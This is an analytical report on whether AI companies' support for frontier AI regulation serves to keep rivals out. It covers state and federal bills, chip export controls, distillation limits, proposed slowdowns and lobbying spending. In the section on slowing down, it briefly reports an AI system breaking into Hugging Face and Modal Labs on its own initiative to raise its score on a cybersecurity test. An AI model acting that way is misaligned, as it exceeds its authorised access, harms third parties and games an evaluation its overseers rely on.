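Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the idea to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from startups and open-source competitors. He warned that the bootleggers usually win, and pointed to the banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which the biggest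 American banks grew bigger.

The comparison helps explain how a campaign for AI safety could serve a company's interests without anyone in the campaign being dishonest. It is less useful as evidence that this has happened, because a determined critic can find someone who profits from almost any law, and economists have not tested the theory systematically. An investor in AI startups who campaigns against regulation alongside people who believe in open software on principle is also in much the same position as Yandle's bootleggers.

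The two groups are also harder to tell apart in AI. The head of an AI company can both fear the technology and sell it, whereas Yandle's preachers did not sell whiskey.

### Why Philip Morris asked for regulation

The tobacco company Philip Morris is an unusually well-documented bootlegger, because lawsuits made its internal papers public. In the 1990s, it and other cigarette makers sued to stop the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating tobacco, and they won in the Supreme Court in March 2000. But Philip Morris had said in February that it was open to some regulation, and it lobbied for years for a law that Congress passed in June 2009. Several public health groups also wanted the law. Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* reported that competitors opposed it and complained that it would strengthen Philip Morris, the market leader.

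Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, found in Philip Morris's papers that the company wanted to repair its image, split the public health groups and set itself apart from other tobacco companies, according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005). One memo, quoted in SourceWatch's *Campaign to Achieve FDA Regulation of Tobacco*, predicted that the other companies would oppose regulation, so Philip Morris could stand out from them as "a good corporate citizen".

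Drawing on the same research, Barker (2009) reports in *Thank You for Regulating* that Philip Morris executives thought regulation was inevitable and preferred to settle its terms while Republicans controlled Congress. When a draft bill in 2000 left out a provision protecting the company from damages claims under state law, its chief lobbyist told congressional staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill any bill without that protection. Philip Morris also publicly criticised two early bills while privately gathering support for them, so that it would not appear to be dictating terms to Congress.

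The tobacco law Philip Morris eventually got restricted cigarette makers but also protected them. According to *Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009), the FDA could restrict advertising and lower the nicotine in cigarettes, and manufacturers had to print large graphic warnings. But the FDA could not ban cigarettes or remove nicotine entirely. Products already on sale in February 2007 did not need the agency's approval, while new ones generally did. Glantz and colleagues argued that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market and Philip Morris led it.

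The case for an entry barrier is weak, however. Barker accepts that advertising limits would hurt lesser-known brands more than Marlboro, but adds that they would probably reduce cigarette sales overall, including Philip Morris's. Earlier legal settlements had also left little advertising to restrict. He calls the split within the industry a mystery. The papers contain much clearer evidence of a desire for respectability and protection from lawsuits than of a plan to crush competitors.

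Philip Morris publicly asked for "tough but reasonable" regulation. A sincere company could have used the same words, and only Philip Morris's internal papers showed what it meant by "reasonable."

### Turning a firm's own practice into law

A company can also gain by asking governments to require what it already does. Philip Morris International (PMI), which sold cigarettes outside the United States, told its managers in a confidential paper, *Developing Regulatory Strategies* (2007), that "regulatory strategy is a business strategy". The paper advised them to recommend that all manufacturers follow "the same high standards PMI uses today" when testing ingredients. It also suggested publishing lists of ingredients before any law required it, and then proposing that the law use the same format.

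Suppose the large firm in the invented example already spends $9 million a year on the precautions the rule would require. The rule would then cost it only another $1 million, while a competitor that has taken none of them would have to spend the full $10 million.

A company with good intentions might behave the same way, since managers who believe a precaution is necessary will naturally adopt it first and then want everyone else to. The rules that the tobacco paper told managers to resist reveal more about motive. They included any power for regulators to eliminate nicotine or reduce it substantially.

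Voluntary standards can also prevent a law, as John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explained in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Citizens who want a law have to spend time and money campaigning for it. If companies improve their behaviour just enough, the remaining benefit of a law no longer justifies the campaign.

Suppose a strict law would be worth 12 to the public and a campaign to pass it would cost 5. The public would gain 7, so people have a reason to organise. If companies voluntarily make improvements worth 8, a law would add only 4, which is less than the campaign would cost. The companies avoid the strict law, and the public is slightly better off, with 8 instead of 7. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found conditions under which everyone gains this way. They also found, in American data on toxic chemicals, that firms cut their releases more when the threat of regulation,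 measured by the membership of conservation groups, was greater.

The two strategies should lead a company to behave differently once a bill appears. A firm that adopted a standard to prevent legislation will oppose making that standard law, while a firm that wants to raise its rivals' costs will ask lawmakers to do so.

### Do AI firms need a legal moat?

A company has little need for legal protection from rivals if its customers have nowhere else to go. The argument that AI firms need a regulatory moat, a lasting legal advantage that keeps rivals from taking their customers, often starts from a leaked Google document. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, circulated it inside the company in April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). The research firm SemiAnalysis published the text in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), but said clearly that it disagreed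 with it.

Sernau worried about open-source AI. In March 2023 someone leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had built for researchers, and within weeks outsiders were improving it. They used low-rank adaptation, which represents the changes to a model in a much more compact form instead of retraining the whole model. An update cost about $100. University researchers built a chatbot called Vicuna for $300. When people compared another cheap chatbot, Koala, with ChatGPT, more than half the time they either preferred Koala or had no preference.

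Sernau concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good. He wanted Google to publish some of its own models and become a leader in open-source AI. He did not suggest asking the government for protection, so the memo is evidence only of a possible motive for seeking legal protection from competitors.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, disagreed with him about the most advanced models. Training one costs a huge amount, but serving another customer costs very little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. That pushes the market towards monopoly, as does the scarcity of computing power, data and skilled staff. They expected fierce competition among less advanced models. They also warned that leading firms might lobby to keep new ones out.

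Later evidence mostly supports Vipra and Korinek on the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, and that the largest training runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027, which few newcomers can pay. Sernau was also wrong about what customers would pay for. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, reported $16.3 billion of revenue in its 2026 prospectus.

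But he was right that a lead in AI does not last long. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (fragments of text) between November 2022 and October 2024. On a website where users vote between answers from anonymous models, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one shrank from 8% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models took about three months on average to catch up. American companies have also been building products on Chinese open-weight models, as Sacks pointed out in 2026.

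Leading AI firms must keep spending heavily to stay ahead. A costly rule would do little to protect them from other frontier developers. A compliance cost of $10 million is 1% of a billion-dollar training run, and Google can afford it at least as easily as OpenAI or Anthropic. The same cost would be prohibitive for someone who adapts an open-weight model for a few hundred dollars. These low-cost competitors are also the most likely to hold prices down, so a leading firm would gain most from excluding them.

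To protect the leading firms, a rule would have to apply to their followers or to the open-weight models those followers build on. If it exempted both, the leading firms would pay to comply and still face the same cheap competition. A rule that covered only American open-weight models would not help them much as long as customers could switch to Chinese ones.

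## Would the AI rules that firms have backed keep rivals out?

Most of the AI laws that leading firms have supported would do little to keep rivals out, because their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newer proposals that would let the government stop a model's release could be much harder on open-weight developers. The table covers the main American rules and bills since 2023, including some that leading firms opposed.

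| Rule | Whom it binds | What it demands | Where firms stood | Obstacle to newcomers and open-weight developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal licensing (idea, 2023) | Developers of models above a capability threshold | Government permission | OpenAI and Microsoft for | Potentially high |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Safety procedures, audits, ability to shut a model down | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic gave qualified support | Low for startups, high for the largest open-weight models |
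| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety plans, incident reports | Anthropic for | Low |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Frontier developers above $500 million | Much the same, with faster reports | Anthropic and OpenAI for | Low |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Large frontier developers | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | Anthropic and OpenAI for; trade groups against | Low |
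| Massachusetts bill (pending) | Large frontier developers | Outside evaluation every 120 days, plus a yearly audit | Anthropic for; OpenAI and Google against | Low |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (pending) | Frontier developers | Independent evaluation; government may block a model | Too recent for a clear record | Depends on the power to block |
| MONITOR Act (pending) | Developers of advanced models | Approval before release | Too recent for a clear record | Potentially high |
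| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | Government testing, safety standards, liability | Too recent for a clear record | Potentially high |
| White House Accord (2026) | Companies that signed it | Safety team, outside auditor | Six large companies agreed to it | None directly |

### From licences to published safety plans

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. Of the proposals in the table, this came closest to the controls on entry that Stigler described. Altman wanted to exempt smaller companies and open-source projects below the threshold, so the effect on newcomers would have depended on where Congress set it. Congress never passed such a law.

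California's legislature passed a different kind of bill in 2024, SB 1047. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it would have required safety procedures before training began, annual third-party audits, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours and the ability to shut a model down completely. Penalties would have risen with the cost of the computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

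SB 1047's $100 million threshold left out nearly all startups, but the bill would have burdened any developer that gave away a very large model. The developer would have had to take reasonable care that other people's cheaply modified versions did not cause a catastrophe. Meta was then the main American company releasing large open-weight models, so it had more to fear from the bill than OpenAI or Google did. OpenAI and Google also opposed the bill, even though it might have protected them from competition, perhaps because they thought the liability would cost them more than the protection was worth.

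Partly because of that fight, later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. SB 53 has two tiers of duties. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, but Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of the other duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded newcomer can therefore train a frontier model and face only the lighter tier until its revenue passes that threshold. Open-weight developers can also comply, because publishing a safety plan does not require control over what others later do with the model.

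New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53 but somewhat stricter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that developers in New York have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that repeat violations can cost $3 million, while California caps fines at $1 million per violation. Even the higher fine is only 0.6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and it is negligible for OpenAI.

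*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York legislators passed an audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiation with "heavy industry influence". If industry did shape the RAISE Act against the public interest, it seems to have done so more by weakening the rules than by using them to keep rivals out.

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law. Several trade groups opposed it, including TechNet, whose representative complained to legislators of "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, the Springfield Business Journal reported.

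The auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own published safety plan, not whether the plan is adequate or the model safe. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives an example of the wording in existing plans: "we may also solicit external expert input". A company can't fail an audit of that sentence, because it doesn't require anything. Allowing such vague plans is the law's main weakness, but it also makes the law a poor barrier to entry, because a newcomer could write an equally vague plan.

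### The split over Massachusetts

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed over a proposal that the Massachusetts Senate attached to an economic development bill in July 2026. *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require large frontier developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks at least every 180 days, hire a compliance auditor every year, and bring in outside evaluators at least every 120 days.

The evaluators would have access to a company's most capable models and would independently judge how dangerous those models are. They would assess how far the models can automate AI research and say publicly whether they disagree with the company's risk report. According to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, the state could not use their findings to halt development.

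Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the audit in Illinois to an annual car inspection and the evaluations in Massachusetts to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. He also warned that the evaluations would slow the release of models that can defend against cyberattacks. That seems overstated, since the Senate's text sets a schedule for evaluations but does not require companies to wait for one before releasing a model. Google also disagreed with Anthropic over the bill, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

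If large developers shared an interest in keeping newcomers out, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google should have been on the same side. According to BillTrack50's summary, an earlier version of the Massachusetts text applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so startups would have been exempt. Anthropic already publishes risk reports on its own models, so it might have less to change than OpenAI and Google. That could give it a slight advantage, but evaluation fees would not drive Google out of business.

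The proposal may not become law. The Massachusetts House passed a version of the bill without the AI provisions, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree on a text.

### The federal bills and the White House Accord

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

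The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill that set uniform national standards and varied duties by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act revives the 2023 licensing idea by requiring approval before an advanced model goes on the market. Hashim and colleagues think the Trump administration already does roughly this informally.

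They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before internal use. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. The bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

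Anthropic had already asked for some of this. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for binding regulation of frontier models. He wanted models to be tested and audited like cars, aircraft and drugs, and their release "blocked or reversed" if they failed (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's leaked draft bill was more cautious, and safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

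The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

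An agreement that binds only the companies that join it cannot shut anyone else out. But its standards could help keep rivals out if Congress later copied them into a law that covered smaller companies, a possibility that worried several experts in Wei's interviews.

### What compliance costs

Cost estimates for AI rules vary widely, and many of them concern laws other than the ones AI firms have backed. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of the strictest rules then under discussion in Europe at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, or $700,000 to $13.4 million for a billion-dollar model. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, so it had a reason to want a low figure.

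Opponents of regulation cite a much higher estimate. The Fortune commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cited industry estimates that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of an AI system. The same percentage appeared years earlier in the debate over Europe's AI Act, and the newer figure may well come from there. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that had worked on the original analysis, objected that 17% applied only to companies that met none of the requirements already. Most companies test whether their products work even when no law requires it.

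Even when no one disputes the estimated cost of a rule, a lobbyist can honestly call it a burden by citing the total, while a company can honestly call it cheap by citing the cost per business. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* describes how California's economists estimated the cost of a risk assessment under the state's privacy rules. They assumed 120 hours of work at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 for each business. If all 52,326 businesses that the privacy law covers had to do one, the total would be about $354 million.

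The commentary in Fortune is more convincing about overlapping state laws. States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and at least 145 became law. A company that sells hiring software may have to keep records for four years in California, complete impact assessments in Colorado and pay for a bias audit in New York City. These requirements are a serious burden for a small company, but they come from rules about using AI to make decisions about people, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose none of them. Sacks's complaint about a "state regulatory frenzy" therefore covers many laws that have little to do with the frontier rules Anthropic promoted.

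Andreessen Horowitz blurs the same distinction. Its paper *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argued that proposals in states such as California and New York burden even small developers with no ties to those states. The revenue threshold is a good answer to that objection for the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because it exempts small developers from them. But startups dispute that such exemptions spare them extra compliance work, as Lawfare noted. They could be right if, for example, large developers use contracts to pass their paperwork on to business partners.

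### How these rules could still become a moat

The conservative commentator Erick Erickson applied the argument about fixed costs to AI audits in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He added that in his essay on slowing AI development, Amodei called for audits but did not mention product liability, which would grow with a company's sales and so cost Anthropic more.

The arithmetic partly supports him. The hypothetical $10 million compliance cost is 2% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, but 0.1% for one with $10 billion, so the smaller company would spend 20 times as much on auditors and lawyers per dollar of sales. That might slow its growth, but few companies of that size would close because of it. Erickson's startups would pay nothing for audits under the state laws while they remained small.

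His point about liability is more useful because the SAFE AI Act contains the kind of liability he has in mind. If Anthropic supported the bill's evaluations but lobbied against its liability provisions, that would fit his account well.

Thresholds can also come to cover more companies over time. Ball (2025) pointed out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover many more models in a few years, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. This is a strong objection to thresholds based on computing power, which gets cheaper every year, but a weaker one to a $500 million revenue threshold, because inflation reduces its real value only slowly.

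Officials could also change the definitions. California's technology department must review them every year, but only the legislature can act on its advice, whereas New York's regulators can write rules themselves. Any lowering of the threshold would be public, and outsiders could then look into which companies had asked for it.

The moat argument is most convincing for open-weight models. As Ball acknowledges, anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power. A disclosure law lets a developer admit this and release the model anyway, but the MONITOR or SAFE AI Act might block the release.

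Suppose a closed model and an open-weight one are equally good at designing computer viruses. The closed model might pass a safety test that the open one fails, because its developer runs filters on its own servers and can suspend suspicious accounts, while a user could strip every protection from the open model within a day.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to letting the makers of patented drugs design the approval process for generic ones. It quotes Amodei telling senators that open-source AI was "going down a very dangerous path", and the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand summarizing Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition". Erickson says Meta is the most exposed competitor. He estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months and that the gap would close by itself unless Washington kept it open.

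Open and closed models differ in the danger they pose as well as in the burden a rule puts on them, which complicates the argument for both sides. If a model can help someone build a weapon, it matters a great deal whether its safeguards can be removed. Ball dislikes much of the proposed regulation and in 2025 thought that open frontier models probably did more good than harm, but he accepts that the problem has no clear solution. A legislator who feared catastrophe might write the same clause as one who wanted to protect Anthropic from competition.

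They would be less likely to agree on its scope. A rule that blocks models able to give real help with biological weapons would allow most open-weight models. A rule that requires approval for every model above a certain size would cover many harmless ones, and would benefit the companies selling closed models much more.

### Laws that match what firms already do

Besides citing the thresholds, defenders of these laws can argue that leading developers already do much of what the laws require. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state bills are converging on published safety frameworks, which several leading companies had before any law required them. If complying with a law costs OpenAI or Anthropic little, it will usually cost a similar competitor little too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes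 faster than detailed rules can.

Critics can use the same fact, since Philip Morris International also wanted governments to adopt its own standards. An AI company gives up so little by supporting such a law that its support is poor evidence of sincerity. But a company that worries about its own future behaviour has a good reason to want its promises written into law, because it might otherwise drop them under competitive pressure.

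The choice of auditors raises a similar suspicion. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators desks, access badges and laptops, and named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to The Alpena News. The Massachusetts bill would partly address this problem by barring evaluators from depending on the developer for money or management, except for a fee at market rates, and by requiring them to disclose their funding to the attorney general. But it would not automatically exclude an evaluator that shares donors with an investor in the company it tests.

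### Chip export controls

Some proposals would help leading American developers more directly than any safety law because they burden competitors and cost the developers almost nothing. Export controls on advanced chips are the clearest example. The United States has restricted sales to China since October 2022 and has changed the limits several times.

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of these chips, so a shortage slows Chinese developers, including those whose open-weight models hold down prices in the United States. Fewer chips for China may also mean more for American buyers. The costs fall on Nvidia and American companies that build products on Chinese models.

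The security case for the chip controls does not depend on Anthropic's commercial interest. The chips can train models that find weaknesses in foreign computer networks, guide weapons or analyse intelligence, so a government that fears losing a military lead has an obvious reason to keep them from a rival. The US government also imposed the first controls before Anthropic had sold anything, so the company's commercial interest cannot explain where the policy came from, though it might explain why Anthropic defends it so vigorously.

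Critics, including Nvidia, argue that the controls encourage China to make its own chips, and that the United States would then lose both sales and leverage. Smuggling also weakens the controls. Hashim and colleagues reported that in December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed, and he said he had not known about it. If smuggling is widespread, the controls do less for security and also weaken any protection they give American developers.

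### Limits on distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Leading developers forbid customers from building competing models this way, and OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of doing it on a large scale. In June 2026 Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, called limits on distillation regulatory capture.

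There are strong reasons to think a ban on distillation would keep rivals out. It would barely restrict a company at the frontier, which has no better model to copy, but it would restrict the companies trying to catch up. SB 53 spares small developers, whereas a general ban on distillation would affect them most. In 2023, Google's Luke Sernau warned about competitors like Vicuna, a $300 chatbot trained on conversations that users had with ChatGPT. A law against distillation would have made that kind of competitor illegal.

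The leading developers trained their own models on text that other people wrote, which also makes it awkward for them to object when rivals train on their models' answers. They would need a careful argument for why OpenAI may learn from a novelist's books but a startup may not learn from ChatGPT's answers.

The security argument against distillation is that it can copy a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. It also undermines export controls, since a Chinese developer can make up for scarce chips by using the results of American training runs. If the developer uses false accounts to get around a ban on Chinese customers, that deception is wrong whatever one thinks of distillation.

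These arguments justify some limits better than others. Action against fraudulent accounts or organised extraction by foreign companies would address the security problem without affecting most American startups. A ban on training with any model's outputs would go much further and be very hard to obey, because AI-written text is all over the web and a developer may collect it without knowing.

### Slowing down together

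The bluntest accusation is that AI companies would be forming a cartel if they coordinated to slow frontier development. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit output or raise prices, which American antitrust law forbids. After Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Amodei had written that it would help "for antitrust reasons" if the government mediated the companies' discussions, or at least enabled them.

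Concerns about antitrust law predate that exchange. A few months earlier, Anthropic's research institute had suggested that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development if companies could verify that their competitors were doing the same. Felstead (2026) warned in Lawfare that antitrust law might prevent such an agreement. Ball had noted in 2025 that developers who share safety research also risk breaking antitrust law and might need a government or private body as an intermediary.

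The safety case rests on what the newest models can do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described how an AI system had broken into the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs, on its own initiative, to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said OpenAI had paused its own training because of the incident and that developers "may have to pace" AI to give society time to prepare. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, compared AI that rapidly improves itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

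The prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline explains why a company that believes this may not slow down on its own. Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Racing gives a developer one more point whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 2. An enforceable agreement to slow down would give each of them 3.

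Two companies tempted to undercut each other's prices face the same payoffs, and an enforceable agreement between them is a price-fixing cartel. The game therefore cannot show whether an agreement is good for the public, because it leaves out the effects on everyone else. Customers lose when companies fix prices, but everyone may gain if a slower pace prevents a disaster.

The companies would probably gain too, because they could spend less on training and sell their existing models for longer before a competitor made them obsolete. Erickson puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 to 2025 at between $10 billion and $15 billion, so a slower race could be worth a lot to it.

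Sacks's legal objection applies mainly to a private agreement. If the Commerce Department set the limits, as the SAFE AI Act would allow, companies would be obeying the law and would not need to make an agreement. The economic objection would remain, because government limits can protect established companies just as well as limits they negotiate.

How well a pause would keep rivals out depends on who has to slow down. If open-weight developers are four months behind and only the frontier companies stop for six months, the frontier companies lose their lead. Amodei's claim that his proposals favour smaller competitors would then be true, and a cartel would have little reason to want a pause. If the followers had to slow down as well, the leaders would keep their advantage. Yet a follower that reaches the same capabilities poses the same danger, so anyone who supports a pause for safety reasons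 will eventually want it to cover the followers too.

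## Do AI firms spend more on weakening rules or on strengthening them?

Most of the AI industry's traceable political spending comes from companies and investors who want lighter rules. Anthropic is the main exception, and its spending has grown quickly. Nobody can calculate the exact split, because American companies must report how much they spend on lobbying but not whether they support or oppose the bills they lobby on.

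### Federal lobbying since 2023

OpenAI began lobbying the federal government in 2023 and spent $260,000 that year, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). The next year it spent $1.7 million. Anthropic started lobbying in March 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that its spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026.

From July to September 2026, the latest quarter covered by filings, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in that same quarter, more than any other big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta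 tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

The table compares lobbying spending by firm in the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, for which a fuller breakdown exists. The figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

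| Firm | July–September 2025 ($ million) | April–June 2026 ($ million) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 5.8 | 5.99 | +3% |
| Google | 3.6 | 3.57 | −1% |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.69 | +35% |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 1.97 | +97% |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.25 | −34% |
| OpenAI | 0.92 | 1.2 | +30% |

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Its spending barely changed, while Anthropic's has grown fastest and is now higher than OpenAI's or Nvidia's.

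These sources do not all count spending the same way. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, puts second-quarter spending by Google's parent company, Alphabet, at $5.3 million, well above Axios' figure for Google. POGO found a 22% rise from the second quarter to the third, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million for its three companies, but Issue One's figures for the same three add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a company's own figure is already meant to include those fees, so adding them would count some money twice.

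If Anthropic had spent all its lobbying money on getting stricter rules and the other five firms in the table had spent all of theirs on getting weaker ones, about 12% of the second-quarter total would have gone toward stricter rules.

AI firms do not oppose every AI law, and some of their lobbying is on other issues. OpenAI supported the New York and Illinois laws, and Meta and Google also lobby on taxes, trade, privacy and online safety. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which took its models offline and set off what Axios called "a scramble to negotiate". Some of Anthropic's record spending that quarter probably went on dealing with the controls. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and in October it subpoenaed both for documents about security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,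 Frame and colleagues, 2026). A company facing these problems would hire more lobbyists even if Congress had no AI bills to consider.

### What the filings leave out

In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI's filings listed copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. That list does not show whether the company wanted stricter or looser copyright law.

Even if lobbying filings showed whether a company was for or against a bill, they would still leave out a lot, because companies often lobby to change a bill instead of killing it. Issue One describes how Meta tried to insert a clause into the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to protect children on social media, that would have given the industry complete immunity from legal claims about child safety and privacy. If Meta had succeeded, it could have supported the bill in public and gained far more than it lost, but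 its filing would have named only the bill.

Trade associations make the lobbying record even harder to interpret. TechNet, which opposed the Illinois audit law, spent $440,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, but its filing does not show how much each member contributed. A company can also endorse a law while paying dues to an association that opposes it.

Federal totals also leave out lobbying in the states, which produce most of the binding rules for frontier developers. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) found that several large technology companies increased their spending on AI policy in New York since 2023. Anthropic first registered to lobby there in July 2025, while the governor was still deciding whether to sign the RAISE Act.

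AI developers are also a minority of those who lobby on AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted 1,448 lobbyists working on AI for software and services companies in 2025, 30% of the total. Lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, a record, according to Bloomberg Government. Many of their clients use AI but don't build it. A bank or hospital group has far more reason to care about a law on automated decisions than about rules for frontier models.

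### Election money and the Bores race

AI firms and their backers have put much larger sums into elections. Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. That is nearly three times what the three companies POGO examined have spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024. Issue One reported that Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two committees of its own, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project. Both focus on state politics.

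Anthropic has paid for much of the effort to strengthen AI rules. It gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, according to Earle (2026) in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. The second donation, of $20 million, came in late July 2026. Anthropic spent just over $3.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, Quartz (2026) reported. Amodei also gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI regulation, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

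Leading the Future's opening commitments alone were at least two and a half times as large as Anthropic's $40 million. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". He is right that the sums are lopsided, but wrong if he meant "all" literally, because Anthropic's money is on the other side.

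The two sides fought most openly over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, and Leading the Future campaigned against him. Groups affiliated with Anthropic spent $10 million supporting him, including $3 million that Public First Action gave to a PAC backing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman.

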